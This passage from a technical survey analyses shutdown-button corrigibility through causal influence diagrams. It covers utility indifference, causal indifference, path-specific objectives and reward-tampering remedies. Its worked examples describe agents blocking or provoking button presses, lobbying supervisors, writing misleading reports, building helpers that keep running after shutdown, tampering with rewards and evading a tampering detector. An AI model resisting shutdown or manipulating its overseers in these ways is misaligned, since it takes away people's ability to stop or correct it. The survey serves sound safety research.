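3. Because the diagram has no cycles, these paths join into one directed path, D → … → B → … → H → … → U.
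4. After imputing a policy at H, this is a path from the agent's only decision through B to utility. By the control criterion, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on B at D.

So if the agent can affect the button and its objective scores what actually happens, any diagram that allows a reason to obey the button also allows a motive to manipulate it. To remove that motive and keep the reason to obey, the designer must either set the rewards so that they cancel the motive, for instance by giving the agent exactly 10 for halting after a press, or use an objective that doesn't count effects that pass through the button.

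The argument does not show that every obedient agent has a control incentive, because a diagram "admits" one if some model with that diagram has it. Step 4 also has a gap. In the copying model behind the control criterion, H copies B and utility copies H, but an agent free to choose H would do better by always choosing 1. That model therefore has a control incentive under some rule for H, but not under an optimal one. Carey distinguishes these cases when extending incentives to several decisions. The running example fills the gap for its own diagram, because halting after a press is optimal there and the control incentive remains.

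Solving H first works because the best rule at H does not depend on the rule the agent followed at D. A diagram is called soluble if all its decisions can be put in an order with this property, which is always possible when the agent remembers its past decisions and observations. For soluble diagrams, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give a test of which chance variables can be worth observing and prove it complete. The test removes nonrequisite arrows one at a time, since each removal may make another arrow nonrequisite. They leave response and control incentives in diagrams with several decisions to future work. If the agent forgets important observations, even the test for useful observations is incomplete, although Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information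 in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some of its conditions are necessary.

### When a press is useful to the agent

An agent can have a control incentive on the button without having a reason to block it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a variable affects utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. The penalty of 20 violates this condition because it makes utility depend directly on the press.

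Suppose there is no penalty, but finishing the task would do harm on background numbers 1 to 6, the 30% of occasions on which a human would press an untouched button. Finishing is worth −10 to the agent on those occasions and 10 on the rest. The agent now leaves the button alone and obeys it, because doing so is worth 7 on average and blocking is worth only 3.5. If it blocked the button, it would finish the task when doing so is harmful on a quarter of all occasions.

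The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on B. If its action stayed at "leave" but the button behaved as it does under blocking, the agent's expected utility would fall from 7 to 4.5. The derivation therefore holds, but the agent's incentive is now to keep the button as it is. A ban on all control incentives would exclude both this agent and the one that blocks.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) bases a proposal for safer agents on this effect. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. It aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what the plan is worth to the human. If the human allows the plan exactly when it is worth at least 0, letting the human decide is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

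The result depends heavily on how the human chooses. If the choice is random and unrelated to the plan's value, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. If the robot is certain of the value, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates utilities from a preference the human communicates. If the human's rationality is bounded, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. Preventing mistaken presses is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that wrongly judged an adult incompetent would have the same reason to keep the switch away.

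### Overriding the agent instead

A designer can also have a supervisor override the agent's actions instead of relying on its choice at H. A response incentive is then a warning sign. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, in settings where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent's policy selected. An agent whose policy takes these overrides into account may steer towards situations where they constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance.

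Whether an agent gains a reason to control the button depends on its learning algorithm. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can give the agent this incentive. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there, whether or not the supervisor would allow that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that its objective leads to a policy that would be optimal if there were no overrides, so the agent has no incentive to defeat them. However, such an agent also fails to notice and avoid damage to itself, because it ignores damage that stops it from carrying out its chosen actions, just as it ignores overrides.

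## Indifference methods: removing the gain from a press or its absence

The obedient agent in the running example blocks its button because a press takes away its 10 units of utility. An indifference method changes the objective so that the agent gains nothing by altering the chance of a press, but still has a reason to halt when the button is pressed. Utility indifference does this by giving the agent extra utility to make up for what it loses through a press. Causal indifference instead scores each plan as if something other than the agent had decided whether the press happens.

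### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that wants to survive would start by taking control of the detonator or the person. An AI that doesn't care about the explosion would probably skip this step, because it makes its plan more complicated and so more likely to fail.

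Armstrong's method works even if nobody understands what the AI's utility function rewards. It uses a chance event X that is connected to the explosives and has two outcomes, 0 and 1. The designer groups all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, the worlds with X = 0 keep their utilities. The designer adjusts the utility of each world with X = 1 by subtracting the average utility of the X = 1 worlds and adding the average utility of the X = 0 worlds. This makes the two averages equal, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X then do not depend on the probability of X.

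Armstrong would like X to be a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant. If the AI learned that X = 0 had become impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. A human's press is harder to handle because the agent can change how likely the press is.

Soares and colleagues apply the method to a press of this kind. Their objective has three parts:

- The task utility, U_N, is what the agent maximises if no press comes.
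- The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards halting after a press.
- The compensating term, f, is added to the shutdown utility after a press. It depends on the agent's first action a, but not on what the agent does after the press.

The compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | B = 0; a] − E[U_S | B = 1; a].

The first expectation gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. Subtracting the second removes the agent's expected gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either. Since f does not depend on the agent's final action, it cannot affect the choice between halting and continuing, so the agent halts whenever the shutdown utility favours halting.

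For the running example, let the shutdown utility be 0 for a complete halt and −20 if anything keeps running, in both cases minus the penalty for the first action. An agent that leaves the button alone expects a utility of 10 without a press and 0 with one, so the compensating term is 10. An agent that blocks or provokes a press expects 9 without a press and −1 with one, so the term is again 10.

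| First action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Utility after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 30% | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Block | 5% | 9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Provoke | 90% | 9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 9 |

The agent now leaves the button alone and halts if it is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the expected utility of any first action equals its expected task utility given no press. The agent therefore won't accept any loss of that expected task utility to change the chance of a press.

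### Getting the payment right

The path D → B → U is still in the diagram. In the running example, the instrumental control incentive is absent only because the payment of 10 exactly cancels the loss, so any error in the payment brings the incentive back.

A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows the same sensitivity. An agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 for each one after that. Each electric car gives a reward of 1 before and after the press. The agent can give up a tenth of its production to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

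Designers will seldom know in advance how much reward for a press would make the agent indifferent. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might start out indifferent and then win the lottery, which would make continuing more valuable and give it a reason to prevent a press. Holtman notes that if people instead chose the reward at the moment of the press, the agent could lobby them over the amount. The compensating term avoids both problems because the agent calculates it from its own expectations.

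It also matters which expected value sets the payment. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that pays the agent what it would expect after reaching a state where someone can press the button. Such an agent may still avoid those states, or turn itself into an agent with no button. Suppose the agent expects 6 from continuing once it reaches a checkpoint with a supervisor, and 10 from a route that bypasses the checkpoint. A payment of 6 makes it indifferent at the checkpoint, but it will still take the bypass. Carey suggests paying what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

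Armstrong expects an AI that rewrites itself to keep the correction in most cases, but warns that it might undermine the correction in other ways, such as by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

### Managing the news

Even an exactly calculated compensating term can leave an incentive to control the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent a task utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses its button on tails. Watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. The compensating term raises the utility after a press to match, which makes building the arm worth 10. The agent therefore builds it, as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent tails.

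The test for an instrumental control incentive detects the problem. Suppose nobody would press the button if the agent only watched. We keep the agent's action at "build the arm", with its payment of 10 after a press, but let the button behave as it would under "watch". The agent then gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 5 instead of 10, so the incentive is present. Carey and Everitt write that indifference methods remove this incentive. Utility indifference does so in the running example, where the background factors behind a press do not affect the value of the task, but not in the coin example.

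The arm and coin examples are harmless, but the same reasoning could lead to much worse behaviour. If people tend to shut the agent down after results that it counts as good news, the agent has an incentive to change the people. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that using counterfactual reasoning, instead of conditioning on whether the button is pressed, might fix this.

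### Causal indifference

*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a version that does so. A hidden die usually lets the button work normally, but with a very small probability one mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability another mechanism pushes it down. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. Its utility counts only the cases where one of the mechanisms acts. It receives the task utility when the button is blocked and the shutdown utility when the mechanism pushes it down, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Nobody can affect the button in these cases, so the agent has no reason to press it or protect it.

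The mechanisms simulate interventions on the button. Apart from a constant factor, the agent maximises

(1 − w) × E[U_N | do(B = 0)] + w × E[U_S | do(B = 1)],

where w is the fixed weight on the world with a press. Carey and Everitt weight the two worlds equally and simply add the two expectations. (They write the human's request as H and let H = 0 mean "shut down", so their H = 0 is B = 1 here.) In the running example, leaving the button alone scores 10 + 0 = 10, and blocking or provoking scores 9 − 1 = 8.

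Under this objective, the arm in the coin example no longer helps the agent. When an intervention holds the button unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the expected task utility is 5 with or without the arm. The objective in effect cuts the causal path from the agent's action to the button. The next section generalizes this idea.

### A helper program that never halts

The two methods lead the agent to prepare differently for a press. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone but can first write a helper program that adds 1 to its task utility. The helper would keep running after a press, so the agent could not shut down completely and would incur the penalty of 20.

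| | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility without a press | 10 | 11 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −20 |
| Compensating term | 10 | 31 |
| Score under utility indifference | 10 | 11 |
| Score under causal indifference | 10 | −9 |

The utility-indifferent agent builds the helper. A press would then bring a penalty of 20, but the compensating term rises to 31, so the agent gets 11 whether or not the button is pressed. The term would rise to match any larger penalty too. Soares and colleagues prove in general that such an agent won't give up even a little task utility to keep its ability to shut down. In their example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site makes no effort to ensure that the machines stop after a press. They explain that this happens because, before a press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises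 task utility and is sure no press will come, which is an apparent strength of the method.

The causally indifferent agent does not build the helper, because the penalty counts in full in the world with a press. But its choice depends on the weights. If that world has weight w, the agent builds the helper when (1 − w) × 1 > w × 20, that is, when w is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Taylor notes that putting almost all the weight on the world without a press gives a variant of utility indifference.

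The designer therefore has to decide how much task utility the agent should give up to remain easy to stop. Soares and colleagues argue that requiring the agent to remain so "at all costs" would not work, because it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. A single penalty may also be hard to set for tasks of very different sizes, because one large enough to rule out a helper worth 1,000 could make the agent far too cautious about small improvements.

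### Conditions for safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which each method leads to safe shutdown. They call shutdown safe if the agent halts when asked, stopping it does no harm on average, and the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks the agent to stop whenever letting it continue would be worse. Both results assume a sufficiently large penalty for failing to shut down.

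For utility indifference, there are four conditions:

1. Whenever the agent's first decision maximises its expected task utility given no press, the human remains vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the agent is still able to obey a request to halt.
3. Whatever the agent's policy, a press and the absence of a press both have some chance of happening.
4. Whatever the agent's policy, shutting it down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0, the level that Carey and Everitt treat as neutral.

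Causal indifference needs only two:

1. For every sufficiently large penalty, the optimal policies keep the human vigilant and make shutdown harmless on average.
2. At least one policy would always obey a request to halt.

The helper program violates the second condition for utility indifference, because building it is the best first decision given no press and makes a complete halt impossible. The second condition for causal indifference still holds, because the agent can obey if it does not build the helper. Causal indifference also does not require that a press and no press both be possible, because it sets the button by intervention.

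Causal indifference also gives a stronger guarantee than utility indifference. Utility indifference guarantees only that the agent obeys requests that occur under its policy. With causal indifference, the agent would also obey a request that its policy never leads to.

Both results depend heavily on the condition that the human stays vigilant. This amounts to assuming that an agent with nothing to gain from influencing the human will leave the human able to judge when to stop it. A later section describes a model by Carey and Everitt in which this assumption fails for both methods.

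### Objections to causal indifference

Taylor raises two objections, and credits the second to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. The first is that the agent will make bad bets, because it plans as if whether the button is pressed did not depend on whether humans want to press it. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that takes 1 unit of task utility and returns 2 if the button stays unpressed. The agent accepts even when a hand is already moving towards the button, because it counts task utility only in the world where the button cannot go down.

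The second problem is that people who press the button and find that it doesn't work may try to stop the agent in other ways, such as with bombs. This would reduce the agent's task utility in the world where the button stays up, so it has an incentive to prevent these attempts, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically, even though it has no incentive to control the button itself. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all the situations it will actually face, and is unsure whether any version of indifference avoids them.

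Users of online AI safety forums have also proposed causal indifference, sometimes as a change to the agent's world model. In that version, the designer deletes every arrow into the button and fixes the probability of a press. If the probability is zero, the agent has no reason to repair a broken circuit that the button needs. If it is 50%, the agent will accept some loss to repair the circuit. But it still assumes its actions can't affect whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to avoid stepping on a button on the floor.

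Another worry is that the agent could disconnect its button or build a copy of itself without one. Whether this benefits the agent depends on the shutdown utility. If that utility rewards only the press, or only halting the original machine, the agent can collect the reward while a copy continues the task. The shutdown utility in the helper example prevents this by penalizing anything that keeps running, but such a rule may be hard to write for a real system. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent in charge of a building site should do after a press. Stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the unfinished building would require parts of the agent to keep working for hours or days.

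One could also try to produce the same behaviour by training an agent in simulations that fix in advance whether people will want to stop it. But once in use, a capable agent may notice that people's wishes are no longer fixed in advance, and its training would then give little assurance about how it will act.

### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman returns to the compensating approach and builds it into a safety layer that a designer can use to transform the utility function of any utility-maximising agent. Holtman claims that the resulting agents meet all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the button, including the requirement about subagents, which utility indifference does not meet. The proofs cover a large class of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the safety features.

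*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) generalises the stop button to an input terminal through which people can keep correcting the agent's utility function. This safety layer partly, and sometimes fully, suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate the correction process. The paper also begins to translate the design into a causal influence diagram.

These results leave the wider problem of corrigibility open. In the later work, Holtman reports a case where an agent provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like. Carey and Everitt, who cite Holtman's work, conclude that no algorithm so far satisfies all of the original informal criteria for corrigibility. An agent can meet the requirements without satisfying these criteria, because the criteria cover more than the button and include a general ban on manipulating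 or deceiving the programmers.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's alternative changes the agent's preferences rather than the causal paths. The agent can prefer one trajectory, or course of events, to another only if both last equally long. If a press ends the agent's run early, the trajectories with and without a press differ in length, so the agent has no preference between them and Thornley's theorem does not apply.

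This lack of preference is more robust than the balance in utility indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two futures because their utilities are equal, a small bonus on one makes it prefer that one. An agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length would still have no preference between two futures of different lengths, however large the bonus.

In 2025, Thornley and colleagues worked towards such agents by training them to choose at random between trajectory lengths. Cullen and colleagues followed in 2026 with deep reinforcement learning agents in their grid worlds. As Thorstad describes the tests, they scored the agents on two measures:

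- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects in a run of a given length with the most that any policy could expect to collect in a run of that length. It then averages this ratio over the lengths the agent chooses.

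The agents came close to the maximum on both.

This definition of usefulness leaves out the loss of performance that Thorstad objects to. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 9. An agent that chooses the length at random collects 5 coins on average, and one that always chooses the long run collects 9, yet both have perfect Usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off keeping the money whether or not he is jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues recognise that the expected number of coins is closer to what usefulness ordinarily means.

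An agent can't leave its button alone without some loss of performance. In the running example, blocking is worth 8.5 under the original objective and leaving the button alone is worth 7, so the designer has to give up 1.5. Thorstad's criticism is stronger when an agent could extend its run without interfering with anyone's decision to stop it. For instance, an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length would have no preference for recharging a low battery, if running out of power counts as the end of its trajectory. A causally indifferent agent would still recharge, because its objective leaves out only the effects of its actions on the button. But it needs a causal model that identifies the button correctly, whereas preferences between trajectories of the same length require only a way to measure how long a trajectory lasts.

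## Path-specific objectives: not counting effects that pass through the button

An obedient agent blocks its button because blocking affects the button in a way that raises the agent's utility. Causal indifference prevents this by scoring each plan both with and without a press, using weights the designer chooses. A path-specific objective scores each plan as if the button behaved as it would have under a default action, such as leaving the button alone. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a kind of path-specific objective.

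### Effects along chosen paths

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Suppose the manufacturer can remove this side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective. The manufacturer needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A trial that gives everyone the same dose of aspirin wouldn't show this, because people take different amounts and also take it for other reasons.

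Pearl describes this as deactivating a causal path, which is different from fixing a variable. The general definition has three steps:

1. Choose a reference value for the cause, and choose the arrows that may carry its effect.
2. Let each variable respond to the new values of its direct causes along the chosen arrows. Along every other arrow, it receives the value that the direct cause would have had under the reference value, with the same background factors.
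3. Compare the outcome in this modified model with the outcome under the reference value. The difference is the path-specific effect.

A variable can therefore have two values in one calculation. In one of Pearl's diagrams, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the effect along X → Z → W → Y, we use the new value of Z to compute W but the old value of Z to compute Y, which no intervention that sets Z to a single value can do.

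In the running example, we let the reference action be "leave" and remove only the arrow from the action to the button. The button's function then receives "leave" whatever the agent does, while the utility function still receives the real action. The resulting utility is U_{B_leave}, the nested potential response from the definition of a control incentive.

| Action | Real expected utility | Expected utility with the button as under "leave" | Path-specific effect |
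|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Block | 8.5 | 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6 | −1 |
| Provoke | 0 | 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6 | −1 |

The 2.5 that the agent gained through the button by blocking no longer counts, but the penalty of 1 still does, so leaving the button alone is now the best action.

### Turning the effect into an objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) trains agents to maximise an effect of this kind. The designer chooses a default action ā and which arrows to keep. The calculation also needs a policy π for the agent's later steps, and the paper uses the one the agent currently expects to follow. As before, fixing the later steps leaves a single decision, so the criterion for control incentives applies.

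They designed the method for what they call delicate parts of the environment. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

- People may have no acceptable ranking of the variable's values, as with political beliefs.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to state it reliably.
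- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward, for instance if the variable is the hardware that computes it.
- The law may forbid rewarding the variable, as when an agent could move a market price.
- The designers may have chosen to keep roles separate, as when a society asks judges to ignore the political consequences of their rulings.

A human's decision to press an off switch fits this description well. Designers would struggle to say how often people should press the button, and an agent that tried to bring about the "right" number of presses would be manipulating those people. The method also requires that the agent's actions seldom harm the variable when they aren't aimed at it, which the next section examines.

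Farquhar and colleagues divide the environment at each step into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, which the agent may freely use. Their Proposition 1 has two parts. First, suppose one removes every arrow into the delicate variables from the agent's present or later actions and from the robust variables those actions can affect. The resulting diagram then admits no instrumental control incentive on Z. Second, apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the path-specific objective for an action a equals

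U_{π, Z_ā, a},

which is the utility when the agent takes action a and then follows π, but the delicate variables behave as they would have under the default action.

The first part follows from the graphical criterion for control incentives, because removing the arrows leaves no directed path from the action to the delicate variable. The second part follows from Pearl's definition, because the action can no longer affect Z, so every function that depends on Z receives Z's default value. The constant is the agent's expected utility under the default action, which is 7 in the running example.

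The arrows from the robust variables must also be removed because an agent can influence a button indirectly. For example, a robot might write a misleading report that leaves its supervisor seeing no reason to press the button. Removing only the arrow from the robot's action to the button would leave the path through the report.

The agent's real surroundings do not change, and it can still block the button. Farquhar and colleagues say the proposition concerns the modified model, because the trained agent's policy is optimal in that model. If training instead produced an agent that maximised its real utility, the original diagram would describe its incentives, and the agent would block the button.

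### Obedience and preparation

In the version of the example with two decisions and a penalty of 20 for continuing after a press, the agent sees the real button before it decides whether to halt. By then it can no longer affect whether anyone presses the button, so the removed arrows make no difference to this decision, and it still halts after a press. At its first decision, with this later rule fixed, the agent scores 7 for leaving the button alone and 6 for interfering. It therefore leaves the button alone and also obeys it, which is the combination sought in the section on response incentives.

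The agent may also have a reason to prepare for a press. The helper program from the previous section adds 1 to the task utility but makes a complete halt impossible, which subtracts 20 from the agent's score after a press. With a 30% chance of a press, the agent's expected score is 0.70 × 11 − 0.30 × 20 = 1.7 with the helper and 7 without it, so it doesn't build the helper. Causal indifference gives the same result if the designer sets the weight on the world with a press to 30%.

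But here the weight comes from how often people would press the button under the default action. If they would press it less than 1 time in 21, the agent would build the helper. A path-specific objective therefore gives an agent little reason to prepare for shutdown if its supervisors rarely need to stop it, unless the penalty is very large.

The choice of default action matters for the same reason. If the designer chose "block" as the default, the agent would still leave the button alone, because interfering is penalized and the agent can't gain anything through the button. But it would plan for a 5% chance of a press instead of 30%. It would score 9.5 without the helper and 9.45 with it, so a slightly better helper would be worth building.

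### Supplying the default behaviour

Computing the objective requires an estimate of what would have happened to the button under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get this estimate.

The most principled method is for the designer to pick a baseline policy that people trust, such as one that leaves the button alone, and simulate how the delicate variable would develop under it. This requires a simulation of the whole system, including the people in it. If no such simulation exists, a designer who knows how the variable usually changes can use a baseline rule that predicts it from its earlier state, without modelling what the agent does. The simplest method is to freeze the variable at its current value, which requires only a record of that value and an expectation that it won't change much.

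The table applies each method to the running example, on the assumption that the baseline rule comes from records of similar machines, whose supervisors pressed the button 25% of the time, and that nobody has pressed the agent's button yet.

| Method | Assumed chance of a press | Leave | Block or provoke | Leave and build the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 30% | 7 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Baseline rule | 25% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
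| Frozen value | 0% | 10 | 9 | 11 |

All three methods remove the gain from interfering, even though the baseline rule is off by 5 percentage points. But with the frozen value, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it builds the helper, as a utility-indifferent agent does. An off switch is a poor candidate for freezing because it is useful only if it can change from unpressed to pressed.

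The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose the designer estimates the chance of a press using a camera pointed at the supervisor's face after the agent has acted. If the supervisor relaxes when the agent blocks the button, the estimate might fall to 5%, and blocking would again score 8.5. The agent could also gain by making the camera give a false reading. If the estimate always matched the button's real behaviour, the path-specific objective would be the same as the ordinary one.

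Farquhar and colleagues add that the estimate should not depend on the policy being trained. If it did, the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy would no longer apply. Experiments alone cannot determine path-specific effects, except over a single step, so each method relies on assumptions discussed in a later section.

### Experiments with path-specific objectives

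Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, neither of which had an off switch. In the first, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short way.

The person's position is the delicate variable. An ordinary agent barges and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent is trained with the person's position held fixed at "on the path", so it gains nothing by barging and takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

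A corrected reward, which neither agent saw in training, subtracts 11 for barging. Under it, the ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1. In another version, the path-specific agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident and then used the open path. It averaged 1.43 under the original reward and 0.9 under the corrected one.

Farquhar and colleagues say that a penalty for barging would have worked just as well in this small world. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that the agent still responds to changes in the delicate variable. This can be a drawback when the variable is a button, because a robot that had broken its button by accident would carry on with its task. The objective would give it no credit for later presses that a repair made possible.

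Their second experiment used a content recommendation simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks recommend articles and get a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and every user becomes more interested in the types of article the system shows them.

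Each network learns only to predict the next click, but every 10 steps an outer training loop replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best. A network performs better when its users have become more predictable, so this selection can favour networks that change their users. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to change users as hidden from a learner that optimises only the next reward, and revealed to the outer loop.

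Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They left the networks' ordinary learning alone and changed only the score used for selection. It was computed with one of three substitutes for the users' current preferences:

- the preferences that users had at the start;
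- the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations;
- preferences from a simple rule, under which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more preferred at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with random recommendations slowing it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

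The drift did not stop. In this simulation, showing people articles changes their tastes, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

Neither experiment tested what happens when influencing someone is the agent's only way to do its job. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes two small games, the second of which tests this case. In the first, the agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned to defend even when weak, which deceives the opponent. An agent trained without credit for its influence on the opponent behaved honestly.

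In the second game, the agent knows a number and gets utility only by influencing another player's guess about it. Under the same training, every policy scored equally, so the agent had nothing to learn. A different method, which checked each new policy for deception and rejected the deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games.

A path-specific objective can also remove good incentives from an off switch. An earlier section described an agent that leaves its button alone because it learns from presses when finishing the task would do harm. With "leave" as the default, the objective scores the agent as if it still received those warnings after blocking the button. The agent scores 7 for leaving the button alone and 6 for blocking it, so only the penalty of 1 deters it from blocking, although its real loss would be 3.5.

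### Earlier methods that fit the scheme

Several earlier methods for other problems also replace the behaviour of a delicate variable with a default. Most address reward tampering, in which an agent changes the source of its reward instead of doing its task. Farquhar and colleagues show how these methods fit into one scheme.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to pick posts that the model expects the user to like. The model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. One way is to train it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

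Freezing the reward function works in a similar way, but it can leave a path through the agent's own later decisions. In work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe a small world where an agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also change the reward on its own, and an ordinary agent does so to earn reward for both rocks and diamonds.

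An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing by replacing that function with a more generous one. But if it is rewarded for collecting rocks and predicts that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, it avoids the user so that it can go on collecting rocks. This motive disappears if the agent plans as if its later actions would also follow its current reward function. It then neither avoids the user nor tampers with the reward, so the user can correct it and it ends up collecting diamonds.

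With a counterfactual reward function, the agent maximises the reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe baseline policy. In the example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It may still have an incentive to learn what the user would have chosen, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could do this by harmful means, such as forceful interrogation.

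Decoupled approval is a less obvious case. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) considers an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval signal but can tamper with it. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

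Suppose the agent tampers with the signal so that every answer rises by 100. The extra 100 goes to whatever action the agent happened to ask about, so on average it favours no action over another. This argument holds only if tampering shifts all answers by the same amount. If the agent could raise the score only for questions about tampering, the method would not protect the signal.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a 3D game where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks.

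| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Agent with feedback it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because the approval agents consider only the supervisor's opinion of their next action and so have no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. An agent trained with penalties from a tampering detector learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

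Farquhar and colleagues class decoupled approval as a method that uses a baseline policy. Its baseline is the agent's own current policy, sampled separately, which goes against their advice that the baseline should not depend on the policy being trained. Uesato and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that their Q-learning version converges to the actions the supervisor approves of, and it converges only with a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

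Krueger and colleagues proposed to address the recommender problem by repeatedly moving the networks between groups of users. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a restricted baseline policy. It weakens the incentive but does not remove it, since each network eventually returns to users it has influenced before. In their simulation, the method slowed drift at first, but it also made the networks more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted further than without it.

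### Recent work with language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied a related method to language models in *MONA*. Their training objective leaves out all of an action's effects on later rewards, instead of only those that pass through one chosen variable. The agent learns only from each step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. They prove that the agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards, although it still has one on the overseer's approval.

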